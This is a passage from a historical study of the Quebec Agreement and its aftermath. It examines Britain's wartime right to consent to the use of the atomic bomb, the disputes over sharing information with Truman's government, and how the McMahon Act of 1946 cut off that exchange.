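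The sceptics have the better case on the text of the agreement, because the three levels of exchange in article five are narrower than the full exchange Roosevelt had ordered on 20 July. Lee describes a further British concession, writing that Roosevelt renewed the collaboration in return for Churchill's agreement to an American commander for the Normandy landings. That may have made the signing easier, but it cannot explain an order Roosevelt had given a month earlier.

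Holding out for the president's wording would have meant relying on a kind of promise that had already failed twice, and the delay would have weakened Anderson's bargaining position. A clause on exchanging information after the war would have been worth more to Britain than broader wording for the war years, but asking for one would have reopened the subject of Britain's postwar aims, which Bush's rule excluded and article four was meant to close.

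The information Britain had received by 1945 is a better measure of the bargain than the draft. The table compares it with what Bush's committee had been prepared to share in December 1942.

| Subject | The rule of December 1942 | What Britain had by 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Nothing | Up to about 30 scientists at Los Alamos, six of them leading groups |
| Electromagnetic separation | Nothing | A team at Berkeley, with Oliphant as acting deputy director |
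| Gaseous diffusion | Unrestricted exchange with the American firms | A mission in New York |
| Plutonium production | Scientific research, but no plant designs | Data from research reactors, but nothing from Hanford and nothing on plutonium chemistry |

Britain had no access to American work on bomb design and electromagnetic separation before the agreement, and afterwards its scientists took part in both. Some of this would have happened anyway, since by March 1943 Bush and Conant already wanted Chadwick and Peierls to talk to Oppenheimer. But a resident mission was much more than a consultation with two physicists, and Groves probably would not have admitted 30 foreign scientists to his most secret laboratory without an order from the president. Churchill therefore got something substantial for his concessions, mostly in subjects where British scientists could help to finish an American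 bomb. They had less to offer on plutonium production, and Britain got less information about it than the committee had proposed in 1942, although the Tube Alloys directorate had estimated that plutonium was much the cheaper route to a British bomb.

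## Consent: whether Britain could veto the bomb's use

The bomb that British scientists were helping to finish would belong to the United States, but articles two and three of the *Quebec Agreement* gave Churchill promises about what the Americans would do with it. In article two, the two governments agreed that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". In article three, they agreed not to pass on "any information about Tube Alloys to third parties except by mutual consent".

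A third party was anyone outside the two governments. That included Japan, allies such as France and the Soviet Union, and, on a strict reading, Canada, which had not signed the agreement.

### Consent, consultation and control

Article two required each government to obtain the other's consent before using the bomb, so either could veto its use. A promise to consult would have only required them to describe their plans and listen to the reply before going ahead. The article made no exception for a surprise attack, but it did not specify who would give consent or in what form.

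Britain's right to refuse consent rested only on an American promise, and Britain had no means of physically preventing the bomb's use. To do that, it would have needed to control something the United States could not do without, such as the aircraft, the airfield or a part of the weapon. In the summer of 1945 the bombs, the bombers and the island airfield at Tinian were all in American hands.

The promise in article two was mutual in form, but in practice it could restrain only the United States, because Britain had no bomb until October 1952, by which time the article was no longer in force. Stimson noticed this, and the article was the only part of the agreement that troubled him. Congress did not know about it and would almost certainly have objected.

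### The consent of 4 July 1945

The Combined Policy Committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who had replaced Dill, reported that the British government "concurred" in using the atomic weapon against Japan. He added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with President Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, at their coming meeting in Berlin. The committee noted that the two governments had agreed. In a note to these minutes, the U.S. State Department's editors cite article two as the reason the Americans needed British agreement.

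Wilson's statement gave Britain's agreement to the use of atomic bombs against Japan. It did not specify a city, a date or a number of bombs, and it set no conditions, such as a prior warning. He made it twelve days before the first test of an atomic bomb.

A few British people knew a great deal about the plans to use the bomb. Penney had helped to choose the targets, and Chadwick was in the room when Wilson spoke. But very little of this reached ministers in London. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, no Cabinet or Cabinet committee had taken part in any nuclear decision before Attlee became prime minister. Churchill had rejected every suggestion that he consult even the ministers for the army, navy and air force. Britain's concurrence therefore came from Churchill and a handful of advisers. Britain held a general election the day after Wilson spoke, and Churchill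 left office when the votes were counted three weeks later. Attlee had been prime minister for eleven days when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

If Churchill had refused consent, the United States would have had to break a promise to go ahead, and Truman might have delayed to avoid a quarrel with his main ally while both were still at war. It is hard to see what else Britain could have done. Its scientists could have gone home, but their work was nearly finished. It could have taken the dispute to the Combined Policy Committee, but the Americans had half the seats. It could not easily have appealed to the public, because the agreement was secret. Churchill would also have risked the postwar collaboration for which he had made his concessions at Quebec.

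Churchill had no wish to refuse in any case. He and Roosevelt had already contemplated using the bomb against Japan, after "mature consideration", in the note they signed at Hyde Park in September 1944. The Americans obtained British agreement and wrote it down, so they evidently thought in July 1945 that article two still applied to them, though whether they would have obeyed a refusal is guesswork.

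### The French scientists and the disclosure clause

Article three caused a dispute that got Britain into trouble. Halban and his colleague Lew Kowarski had escaped from France in June 1940 with the French stock of heavy water. In Paris they had worked with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, and the group had applied for patents on ways of releasing atomic energy. Britain acquired rights in these patents before the Quebec Agreement and in return undertook to look after French interests in them. The Americans do not seem to have known about this arrangement when Churchill promised to tell third parties nothing without American consent.

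The two promises came into conflict after the liberation of Paris in August 1944. Halban wanted to see Joliot-Curie, and Anderson thought Britain owed the French at least that much. John Winant, the American ambassador in London, allowed the visit, and Halban went to Paris in November. Halban maintained afterwards that he had discussed patents and given away no secrets. Groves did not believe him, regarded the visit as a breach of article three, and complained to the president through Stimson.

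Britain gave way. Halban, who had already lost the directorship at Montreal, could not leave North America for a year, and Anderson put off French requests for a part in the project until after the war. Whatever Britain did, it would have broken faith to some degree with one partner or the other. Joliot-Curie could complain and might later look for help elsewhere, but Groves could cut off the heavy water and reactor data on which the Montreal laboratory depended.

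Article three applied to both governments, but Britain had more reasons to want an exception. It had taken in refugee scientists from several countries and made promises to some of them, and it would have to get along with neighbouring France after the war. The Americans had fewer such ties. By agreeing to the article, Churchill had in effect given Washington a say in Britain's dealings with its neighbours.

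Stimson raised the question of whether to tell Stalin about the bomb at the meeting of 4 July 1945, after Wilson had spoken. He feared that relations would suffer if the Americans said nothing to Stalin in Berlin and then used the bomb a few weeks later. He thought that if the talks were going well, Truman might say that the work was advancing and that the Americans would soon try to use a weapon, but should decline to give details. Stimson told the committee that he had already given the president this advice. Article three required British consent to such a disclosure, but Stimson was only keeping his British colleagues informed.

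### From consent to consultation

Article two came up for revision within four months of the war's end. When Attlee and Mackenzie King visited Washington in November 1945, Anderson, who had negotiated the Quebec Agreement for Britain, and Groves drew up and signed a paper proposing a new agreement to replace it. The paper proposed that each government promise "prior consultation" before using the bomb, which would have removed the British veto.

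The American documents suggest that this change did not take effect at once, although some accounts say it did. According to Arneson, the three leaders asked the Combined Policy Committee to recommend new arrangements, and the committee never agreed on any. In April 1946 its American members were still objecting that a British proposal would change the basis of cooperation established by the Quebec Agreement. They would hardly have raised that objection if they thought that basis had already been replaced. The strongest evidence is that American officials were working hard in late 1947 to remove the consent clause, which would have lapsed two years earlier if the change had taken effect at once.

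They were doing so because Congress had found out. The McMahon Act had transferred the Manhattan Project to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress to oversee the agency. According to *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, Makins visited the five commissioners on 29 January 1947. Each told him that the wartime agreements on raw materials would soon have to go before the joint committee. Lewis Strauss, one of them, read parts of the Act aloud to him. They advised treating the wartime arrangements as ended and negotiating new ones.

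Five days later Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the Combined Policy Committee an official warning. According to the U.S. State Department's minutes, he said that if Congress had to know, Washington would try to tell the British and Canadians beforehand, so that they could inform their own parliaments at the same time. Congress's joint committee heard an oral summary of the Quebec Agreement on 12 May 1947, seven years before Britain's Parliament heard the terms.

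Two senior Republicans on the committee, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were particularly disturbed to learn that another government could forbid the United States to use its own bomb. They were still pressing the point in mid-November, when they met the defence secretary, James Forrestal, and Acheson's successor, Robert Lovett. Forrestal noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that the senators believed the agreement required Canada's consent as well as Britain's. In fact, it required only Britain's. Lovett tried to explain Britain's concern that it would be exposed to reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in a European war. He then listed the State Department's aims for the coming talks with Britain, the first of which was "scrapping" the consent clause.

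Vandenberg was satisfied with this plan, but said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain if Lovett did not get what he was seeking. The threat mattered because Vandenberg chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan for European recovery, and Britain badly needed dollars.

In April 1954 Bernard Braine, a Conservative MP, cited Vandenberg's published papers and asked Churchill whether Britain had given up its veto in return for Marshall aid. Churchill sidestepped the question in the exchange recorded by Hansard (1954), the official report of Parliament's debates. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), which cover a discussion on 24 November, show that American officials had decided against trading aid directly for uranium. Lovett did warn his colleagues that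 if they failed to settle with Britain soon, Congress might link the dispute to the Marshall Plan. This threat made the Americans more anxious to settle, but these records show no agreement to exchange the veto for aid.

On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a new working arrangement, the modus vivendi, which dealt mainly with uranium but also ended the consent clause. They recorded it in the minutes of a Combined Policy Committee meeting, the same informal method Britain had used to give its consent to the bomb's use two and a half years before.

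Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the joint committee on 21 January that all the "embarrassing political provisions" had gone, including the one about the bomb, which he said appeared to bind the United States "to consult with the United Kingdom". He was understating what he had won, since the senators he was addressing had been angry about much more than consultation.

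### Truman's word, December 1950

Less than three years later, the British again wanted a promise about the bomb's use. On 30 November 1950, with Chinese troops driving back the United Nations forces in Korea, Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was actively considering using the atomic bomb. Attlee flew to Washington. A State Department position paper predicted that he would ask for consultation before any use of the bomb, and probably for a right of consent. The paper recommended that the president stress his desire to stay in agreement with the British but accept no commitment that would restrict American action.

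Truman went further when he and Attlee met on 7 December. Jessup (1950) wrote in *Memorandum for the Record* that the president called the two governments partners in the matter and said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, saying that if a man's word was no good, it "wasn't made any better by writing it down", and Attlee thanked him.

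Truman's officials had the promise withdrawn within a day. During the last session, the president left the room to discuss wording with Acheson, Lovett and others. Lovett reminded them of the trouble the old consent clause had caused with the senators. Arneson drafted two sentences for the communiqué expressing only Truman's desire to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use, and Attlee accepted this wording.

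The British record of the meeting on 7 December included Truman's promise, and the Americans asked the British to delete it, arguing that the president had since corrected himself. Jessup noted in January 1951 that the British did not accept this argument for their own files but left the passage out of the copy they gave to Washington. Attlee therefore had only a private British record of a promise the Americans did not recognise, which put him in a weaker position than Churchill at Quebec, where the president had signed a written agreement.

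### The arguments in Parliament

MPs knew that some wartime agreement existed, but not what had become of it. On 22 March 1951 Raymond Blackburn, an independent, told the Commons that Britain had a right to be consulted over the bomb and asked whether Britain had lost that right. He relied on Truman's remark in October 1945 that Britain, Canada and the United States were in "equal partnership" on atomic energy. He also thought Truman had recognised the right by consulting Churchill before Hiroshima. Attlee had already declined to tell him whether the partnership still held.

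Blackburn also made an argument that did not depend on any agreement. American aircraft capable of carrying atomic bombs into the Soviet Union were stationed in Britain, so the British would be among the first targets in a war. The bases gave Britain a better foundation for a say over the bomb's use than the old clause had, because a government has some real power over what leaves an airfield on its own soil, though Britain still could not stop an American bomber taking off from Nebraska.

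Kenneth Younger, the minister who replied, told the House that no formal agreement now regulated atomic cooperation and that the wartime arrangements had been "modified" (Hansard, 1951). He did not say that Britain had given up its veto in 1948. He could say little because Washington had refused the government's request to publish the wartime agreement. Churchill, now leader of the opposition, supported the government. He thought the agreement had passed "out of current events into history" and that publishing it would do no harm, but he considered Britain absolutely bound not to do so without American approval. Mutual consent was still required for disclosure, which kept the British public from learning that it was no longer required for the bomb's use.

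On 5 April 1954 Churchill, who was prime minister again, read out the main articles of the Quebec Agreement in the House of Commons with President Eisenhower's permission. The United States had tested a very large hydrogen bomb in the Pacific on 1 March, and Labour MPs were attacking him for failing to get information about it or to restrain the Americans. He said that Labour had abandoned the "all-important provisions" on consent and information, and that he would not take the blame for a position he had inherited (Hansard, 1954). He also argued that the two countries' promise never to use the bomb against each other showed that the agreement was meant to last well beyond the war.

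Amid uproar, Attlee denied the charge. "We did not abandon any of these agreements," he said, arguing that the McMahon Act had prevented the Americans from carrying them out. This was a fair answer about the exchange of information, but not about the veto. The Act did not forbid a president to ask for British consent before using the bomb, and article two remained in force for seventeen months after the Act, until Attlee's government agreed to end it.

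Churchill, however, was making much of a right whose value was already doubtful when Labour gave it up. Makins, by then ambassador in Washington, also doubted its value. Shortly before the Bermuda conference of December 1953, he spoke privately to Douglas MacArthur II, a State Department official and the general's nephew. MacArthur's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Makins's view that the wartime agreements were "obviously for the duration of hostilities", and that Churchill was still bitter about promises he thought Roosevelt and Truman had broken.

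The questions continued for weeks. On 8 April the Labour MP Tony Benn asked whether the agreement had covered the hydrogen bomb, which did not exist in 1943. According to Hansard, Churchill answered that he would have applied it to the new weapon if it had still been in force. Benn pointed out that the White House and Truman had both said it did not apply. Hansard records that on 4 May a Conservative, Walter Bromley-Davenport, complained that since 1948 "our finger is no longer on the safety catch". Britain had lost an American promise to ask before using the bomb, but it had never controlled the weapon itself.

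Churchill's most awkward exchange came on 13 April, when Labour members asked who in Britain had approved the agreement. He called it "solemn, formal, and official", but conceded that Parliament had never ratified it because it was too secret to reveal. He said he had addressed a telegram about it to the War Cabinet, but an official had cut out the words "Tube Alloys" in red ink. Attlee, who had been deputy prime minister, suggested that the War Cabinet had learned only that some agreement existed, not what it contained. According to Hansard, Churchill did not think he disagreed. Most War Cabinet ministers therefore did not know that the Americans needed their consent to bomb Japan, even though Britain gave it in their name.

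## Why the wartime promises did not bind the peacetime government

Neither the US Senate nor Parliament had approved the Quebec Agreement. Roosevelt made it as an executive agreement, an international agreement that a president makes without the Senate's consent. After the war, Britain based its claim to American information on this agreement and on later, even less formal papers.

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. Roosevelt could make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress, so he could commit the country quickly and in secret. But inside the United States a later statute overrides such an agreement, and officials must obey the statute even if this breaks the agreement. The other country can still complain, because under international law a government cannot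 normally use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a promise.

Because the Quebec Agreement was secret, Britain could complain only in private. As late as 24 March 1951, Truman refused Churchill's personal request to publish it. According to *Page 22 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he thought publication would mislead people unless the governments also disclosed how they were then cooperating.

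Some American officials doubted that the agreement had ever bound anyone but Roosevelt and Churchill. In a 1989 interview, Arneson recalled that Bush and Conant had worried that Roosevelt had probably exceeded his war powers at Quebec. He added that an executive agreement bound only its signatories, and that the British were still relying on this one after Roosevelt had died and Churchill had left office. Roitto (2015) quotes the interview in *Dissenting Visions*, a study of British atomic policy in 1945 and 1946.

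The doubt about war powers was reasonable, because a wartime commander has less obvious authority to make promises about peacetime. The point about signatories was weak, because leaders sign for their governments. American officials would hardly have released Britain from its promises about uranium because it had changed prime minister. Nor would they have needed to negotiate away the consent clause in 1948 if it had lapsed when Roosevelt died. A note to Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Acheson)* records that the State Department later printed the agreement in its series of treaties and other international acts.

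The changes of leader in 1945 mattered in a more practical way. Roosevelt died in April, Churchill lost office in July and Stimson retired in September. In 1943 Roosevelt had overruled his officials after Hopkins reminded him of his promise to Churchill, but by April 1946 Hopkins was dead too. Truman had to learn about Roosevelt's promises from whatever papers survived and from officials such as Bush and Groves, who had opposed much of the sharing.

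### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Roosevelt and Churchill made their most generous promise in the Hyde Park aide-mémoire of September 1944, a note of three short paragraphs. In the first, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. In the second, they agreed that "full collaboration" in developing Tube Alloys "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". In the third, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they ordered enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had urged both of them to be more open about the bomb to prevent an arms race.

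The Hyde Park aide-mémoire was much better for Britain than anything in the Quebec Agreement because it applied expressly to the period after the war, covered weapons, and did not let the United States end the collaboration alone. Its weakness was the word "continue". The collaboration of September 1944 was the limited kind that article five allowed, and on the day of the Hyde Park meeting the Combined Policy Committee approved the restrictions on the Montreal laboratory. An American lawyer could therefore accept the aide-mémoire as binding and still argue that it entitled Britain only to the same limited collaboration.

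Hardly anyone in Washington knew about the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. According to Brown, Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government, and it proved a dead letter. The claim that he never disclosed it may be slightly too strong, because Churchill's secretary noted on the British copy that one copy had stayed with Roosevelt and another had gone to Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, to hand to Cherwell. Leahy also mentioned the atomic discussion in his memoirs, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Hyde Park meeting points out. But Roosevelt did not tell the people running the atomic project, and Leahy was not one of them.

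The American copy then went missing. *The perils of codewords* (Sweeney, 2018) repeats the story that filing clerks saw the words "Tube Alloys" and assumed the paper was about naval torpedo tubes. Before the Berlin conference of July 1945, Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. Churchill explained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* that a special section of the Air Ministry had photographed the document and a trusted officer had flown it out. A copy later turned up among Roosevelt's papers at Hyde Park.

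The misfiling of the American copy does not explain what followed, because Stimson received a photograph of the British copy months before Truman and Attlee first discussed atomic energy, and the serious quarrel did not begin until 1946. The loss did put Britain in the awkward position of supplying the only evidence for its own claim. Although the Americans now had the text, none of them could explain what Roosevelt had meant by it.

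### The November 1945 memorandum

Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 hoping for a commitment from the new president, Truman, and came away with two documents. One was a public declaration, dated 15 November, in which Attlee, Truman and Mackenzie King called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Herbert Morrison, a senior minister, read it to the House of Commons that evening.

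The three leaders offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same. They would share "detailed information concerning the practical industrial application of atomic energy" with other members of the United Nations only once there were enforceable safeguards against its use for destruction, because much the same processes would make bombs (Hansard, 1945).

The other document, the November 1945 memorandum, was secret and three sentences long. In it the leaders said they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" between the three countries. They agreed that the Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust, the joint body that bought uranium and thorium ore, should continue "in a suitable form", and asked the committee to recommend arrangements.

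At 9 a.m. on 16 November, Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as Secretary of War, chaired the meeting that settled the wording. Groves wanted to promise full and effective cooperation only "in the field of basic scientific research". Anderson resisted, and Patterson decided in favour of the British text. Groves later complained that Patterson, a lawyer, had thought the change would make no difference. Truman and Attlee signed at 10.15 a.m., and Mackenzie King signed in Ottawa the next day.

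Anderson won the argument over a phrase, but the sentence containing it said only that the leaders *desired* cooperation. They asked a committee to work out what that cooperation should be, so they had agreed mainly to seek an agreement. At a meeting the day before, the Americans had warned that new legislation might change whatever the two sides settled, and Roitto found no sign that the British objected.

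Groves got his wording into a longer paper, which he and Anderson signed that same day as the outline of an agreement to replace the Quebec Agreement. It limited "full and effective cooperation" to basic research. Anderson had accepted in the text for the committee a limit he had refused in the text for the president. Roitto wonders whether this was deliberate or a late-night slip. Anderson may have thought that the president's signature would count for more.

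On 4 December the Combined Policy Committee had both papers before it. According to the minutes in the U.S. State Department files, Patterson described the longer one as "a preliminary working paper" that he wanted to turn into a formal agreement, while Halifax took it as general guidance on how to carry out the leaders' request. The paper limited Britain to basic science, so each man was arguing against his own country's interest. On Halifax's view the committee should follow that limit, while on Patterson's it was only a suggestion. The committee then told Groves, Makins and a Canadian colleague to draft the new text "in the form of an executive agreement". Nobody seems to have proposed a treaty, despite the trouble the previous executive agreement had caused.

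### Article 102

The early 1946 draft gave Britain everything it could reasonably have wanted. It provided for full and effective cooperation in exchanging the information each government needed for its own atomic programme. Britain's programme would include large plants, so the exchange would have covered their design, subject to arrangements approved by the Combined Policy Committee. Anderson told Attlee on 9 February that he was satisfied.

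Six days later James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told the committee that the three governments could not keep such an agreement secret. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every international agreement they make after the Charter came into force on 24 October 1945, and the United Nations then publishes it. The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire predated the Charter, but any replacement would have to be registered. Lester Pearson, the Canadian ambassador, agreed.

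The legal point was sound, but the Charter's penalty is mild. A government that fails to register an agreement cannot rely on it before any organ of the United Nations, and Britain was unlikely to take a secret atomic agreement there. The November 1945 memorandum was also signed about three weeks after the Charter took effect, and nobody had registered it. Groves claimed in his memoirs that he knew when the leaders signed it that secret cooperation would conflict with the Charter, but he does not seem to have told the British.

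Publication would have caused political trouble. Byrnes said that, as far as he knew, Truman had asked the Senate's atomic energy committee about the drafts, and that this would amount to publishing them. The Americans also feared Soviet objections and damage to the planned United Nations commission. In a report to London on 19 February, British officials in Washington concluded that the Senate was the real obstacle. Several of Roosevelt's secret arrangements had recently become public, including his promise of the Kuril Islands to the Soviet Union, and the disclosure of another would have been most unwelcome.

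Britain tried to get round the difficulty by avoiding a new agreement. It proposed instead that the Combined Policy Committee record in its minutes that cooperation would continue until the United Nations had finished its discussions. The American members replied that this would still change the basis set at Quebec, so the governments would have to report it.

Less than two years later the Americans did almost exactly what Britain had suggested when they replaced the Quebec Agreement with the modus vivendi, a secret minute of the same committee. By then they wanted uranium and an end to the British veto, and Article 102 did not stop them. Roitto, who thinks they were using the Charter as an excuse in 1946, points out that they willingly kept other secret arrangements that suited them. Byrnes may well have believed what he said about the law, but he would probably have found a way round it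 for an agreement he wanted.

### The meeting of 15 April 1946

The committee met again at the State Department on the afternoon of 15 April and reached no agreement. The Americans rejected the proposed minute, with Canadian support, and when the British asked for a counter-proposal they had none. The discussion turned to what the three leaders had meant in November. Byrnes said he had asked Truman, who could not remember exactly what he had intended. Byrnes was sure the president had not known he was promising technical information when he signed.

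Byrnes also had a better argument, which was that the leaders had agreed to continue their existing cooperation, and Britain was now asking for something closer than it had enjoyed even during the war. This was true of plants but less true of the exchange in general, because the Americans had stopped supplying information when the war ended, pending new arrangements, and had left little to continue.

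The British members warned that the United Nations might take a long time to agree on control, or might fail, and that the partnership would decay in the meantime. They asked the committee to give Groves written instructions on what to share. Byrnes replied that only the heads of government could decide what their own words meant, and the dispute passed to them.

Three days later Byrnes told Halifax that he had not known of the November talks at the War Department, or of any papers signed there, until shortly before the recent meeting. He must have forgotten, because the minutes of 4 December show that he chaired the committee's discussion of both documents.

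### The telegrams

Attlee cabled Truman on 16 April, Truman answered on the 20th, and Attlee replied at length on 7 June. Truman quotes or summarises all three messages in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs published in 1956. He recalled the British position as being that, until international control took effect, the Americans should either make atomic weapons available to Britain or supply the data it needed to start making its own. The telegrams were almost entirely about sharing knowledge rather than supplying weapons.

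Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own plants because it expected to share in the results, so what the Americans had learned belonged to both countries. He held that "full and effective" cooperation had to include the design of plants, since that was what Britain lacked. He also argued that the Americans could not reasonably treat the partnership as over while the two countries were still sharing ore.

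Attlee's account of what Britain gave up began with Roosevelt's October 1941 proposal to coordinate the two projects. Britain had agreed to help the American project, he wrote, "in the confident belief" that the knowledge gained would be "made freely available". This had left British scientists free to concentrate on radar and jet propulsion.

This account is inaccurate for 1941 and 1942. Churchill kept the British and American projects separate when Roosevelt offered to combine them, and by December 1942 Britain had ruled out wartime production and received no American promise in return.

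Attlee's claim is much stronger for the period after August 1943. Britain sent its best people to work on an American bomb when they might have made a modest start at home, and the preamble to the Quebec Agreement supports him to that extent. However, neither the preamble nor the articles promised Britain the designs of the plants it had agreed not to duplicate.

Attlee could have supported the claim that the knowledge was joint by quoting Truman's remark of October 1945 about an "equal partnership", though Truman began it with "as nearly as I can find out" (Hansard, 1951). The leaders' public declaration also described the United States, Britain and Canada as the countries "which possess the knowledge essential to the use of atomic energy". Attlee wrote that the Americans had accumulated engineering knowledge only because the wartime arrangements had put the plants in the United States.

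Britain's claim to have earned the knowledge is hard to answer. But even while the two countries were working together, the Quebec Agreement did not entitle Britain to all of it, and no British scientist had a right to see Hanford. When the partners wanted to divide rights in their joint work, they did so explicitly, as in the patent scheme of September 1944. They made no such arrangement for knowledge of the production plants.

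### What "full and effective" meant

The dispute over the phrase was closer than either leader admitted. Truman told Attlee that the words were "very general", and he took them to cover only basic scientific information. Groves had tried to write that limit into the memorandum, but Patterson had refused. Because the parties had considered the limit and left it out, Truman could not easily claim later that it had been there all along.

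Truman could, however, have cited the Quebec Agreement. Article five promised "full and effective interchange" in scientific research and covered plants in a separate sentence, under a stricter rule. Anyone who knew that agreement might expect "full and effective" to have the same scope in 1945. Anderson, who had negotiated both texts, had signed a paper on the same day as the memorandum that used the words in that way. Attlee's reading fits the memorandum if it is read alone, but the papers around it support Truman's. Under either reading, the memorandum expressed a desire for cooperation and did not oblige the United States to hand over blueprints.

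Truman also wrote that "no one at any time informed me" that the memorandum was meant to oblige the United States to help build another atomic plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had. This may be true of Truman personally, but his government knew what Britain was planning. On 15 November, the day before Truman signed, Anderson told Patterson, the Secretary of War, that Britain would build its own research and production plants, and Patterson offered to recommend that the president give Britain a free hand in industrial development. Attlee added in June that his officials had mentioned large plants again while the agreement was being drafted. A government is normally responsible for what its Secretary of War has been told, but this knowledge did not amount to a promise to help build the plants.

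Canada, the third signatory, might have settled what the phrase meant, but Mackenzie King declined when Attlee urged him to take a strong line on it. A Canadian diplomat instead wrote to Acheson on 29 April that King's understanding was "indicated by the fact" that Canada had always given the Americans full information about its work. An American official was stationed permanently at Chalk River. Read literally, this helped Attlee, because Chalk River was a plant and Canada was evidently treating full cooperation as including it. But the diplomat did not claim that the United States owed the same in return. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, called the letter a way of "escaping from the predicament" of giving any interpretation.

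### Quebec and Hyde Park in the argument

Truman said everyone agreed that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to give Britain plant designs after the war. Attlee disagreed, replying that the agreement had provided for a complete exchange of ideas and information and had not ruled out exchange on large plants.

Truman was right about the Quebec Agreement. It promised a complete exchange of information only among the members of the Combined Policy Committee and their advisers, and its rule on plants let Britain request information but gave it no right to receive any.

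But Truman's answer dealt with the wrong document. In the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, signed a year after the Quebec Agreement, Roosevelt had promised full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Truman never mentions it in his account of the telegrams, although it was the only text in which an American president had said that the United States would need British agreement to stop collaborating. It might not have won Attlee the designs of a plant, because it promised only that collaboration would "continue", but it was a good answer to the claim that nothing was owed after the war. British officials may have thought that citing a paper Roosevelt had hidden from his own advisers would only irritate those advisers' successors.

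### Ore, international control and exposure to attack

Attlee's simplest argument was about ore. The Americans were content to continue joint control of raw materials, so why, he asked, "should we abandon all further pooling of information?" No text made one depend on the other, but the memorandum of November 1945 had dealt with both. In December, Byrnes, Patterson and Bush had reaffirmed a policy of seeking exclusive control of uranium deposits wherever they might be. Groves had asked for the reaffirmation because so many members of the committee had changed. The part of the partnership that supplied American plants had evidently continued despite the change of leaders.

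Truman's most serious objection was that a deal with Britain would undermine international control. He did not want people to say that "on the morning following" the declaration of 15 November he had agreed to help build another atomic plant. Attlee replied that the special relationship of the three governments was a matter of record and had been the reason they took the initiative. He saw no inconsistency in continuing it until a wider system could replace it.

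The declaration supports Attlee's position fairly well. The leaders were worried about spreading industrial information before there were safeguards, but they did not say whether this applied among themselves. Attlee told Truman that they had left the subject out because they had already provided for it in private. The Soviet Union might not have accepted that distinction. A secret agreement to build plutonium plants in a third country would have made an American proposal for inspection look inconsistent, and Truman had a duty to consider that regardless of what he had signed.

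Truman lost little by waiting because he already had a bomb, but Attlee stood to lose more and did not expect much to come of it. *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*, published by the Australian foreign ministry, records Attlee telling Commonwealth prime ministers in the spring of 1946 that he was inclined to be sceptical about control through international inspectors and thought that any system would have to develop in stages.

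American officials also had a military worry, which Truman did not press in the passages he later quoted. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium for research and for eventual industrial or military use. According to Arneson, this raised "very sharply" the question of whether any agreement should help to put such reactors in a country so exposed in a future war. Presumably the Americans feared that an enemy might bomb or capture the reactors.

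The fear was sensible, and it had nothing to do with what anyone had promised. It was also hard on Britain. The wartime work had been done in North America partly because Britain was exposed to German bombing, and this had left the engineering knowledge in American hands. Britain's vulnerability to attack was now a reason for keeping it there.

### After the telegrams

Truman never gave Attlee a substantive reply to the message of 7 June. He said he could not discuss policy towards Britain until Congress had acted, and on 1 August he signed the McMahon Act.

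Attlee had a strong case on grounds of fairness. Britain had contributed scientists and early research to the joint effort, and had accepted an arrangement that gave the United States all the plants and Britain none. The Americans had gone on using the parts of that arrangement they needed. But Attlee wanted plant designs, and no document signed by an American president clearly promised them. A court might have given weight to what Britain had done in reliance on the partnership, but there was no court to hear the case, and the governments were arguing over texts that Britain had helped to write.

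Early in 1947, Makins suggested to Acheson that the United States had been obliged to exchange information until Congress restricted it, and had failed to do so while it was still free to. He suggested that it might therefore treat the Act as covering only later discoveries and give Britain what it had known before August 1946. Acheson saw "no possible legal basis" for this. He wanted to end the wartime agreements and put relations on a footing that both governments could "make public without embarrassment".

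In June the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, that people in London felt the United States had not observed the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. Douglas replied, as he reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, that the law now prohibited a full exchange of information and his government had to obey it. This was correct, but it did not account for the year between Japan's surrender and the Act, when no statute prohibited such an exchange.

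## How the McMahon Act closed access

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the statute that Douglas cited to Bevin, does not mention Britain. Most of it concerns domestic questions, such as who would own the American plants and how much influence the armed forces would have over them. The rules that cut Britain off fill a few paragraphs and apply to every foreign country.

### What Congress prohibited

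The McMahon Act created a legal category called restricted data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to generate power. A calculation about bomb design became restricted data the moment someone made it, without anyone having to classify it, and lawyers later described such information as "born secret". According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American secrecy rules, the McMahon Act and the 1954 Act that replaced it are the only statutes Congress has passed that set up a programme to restrict information.

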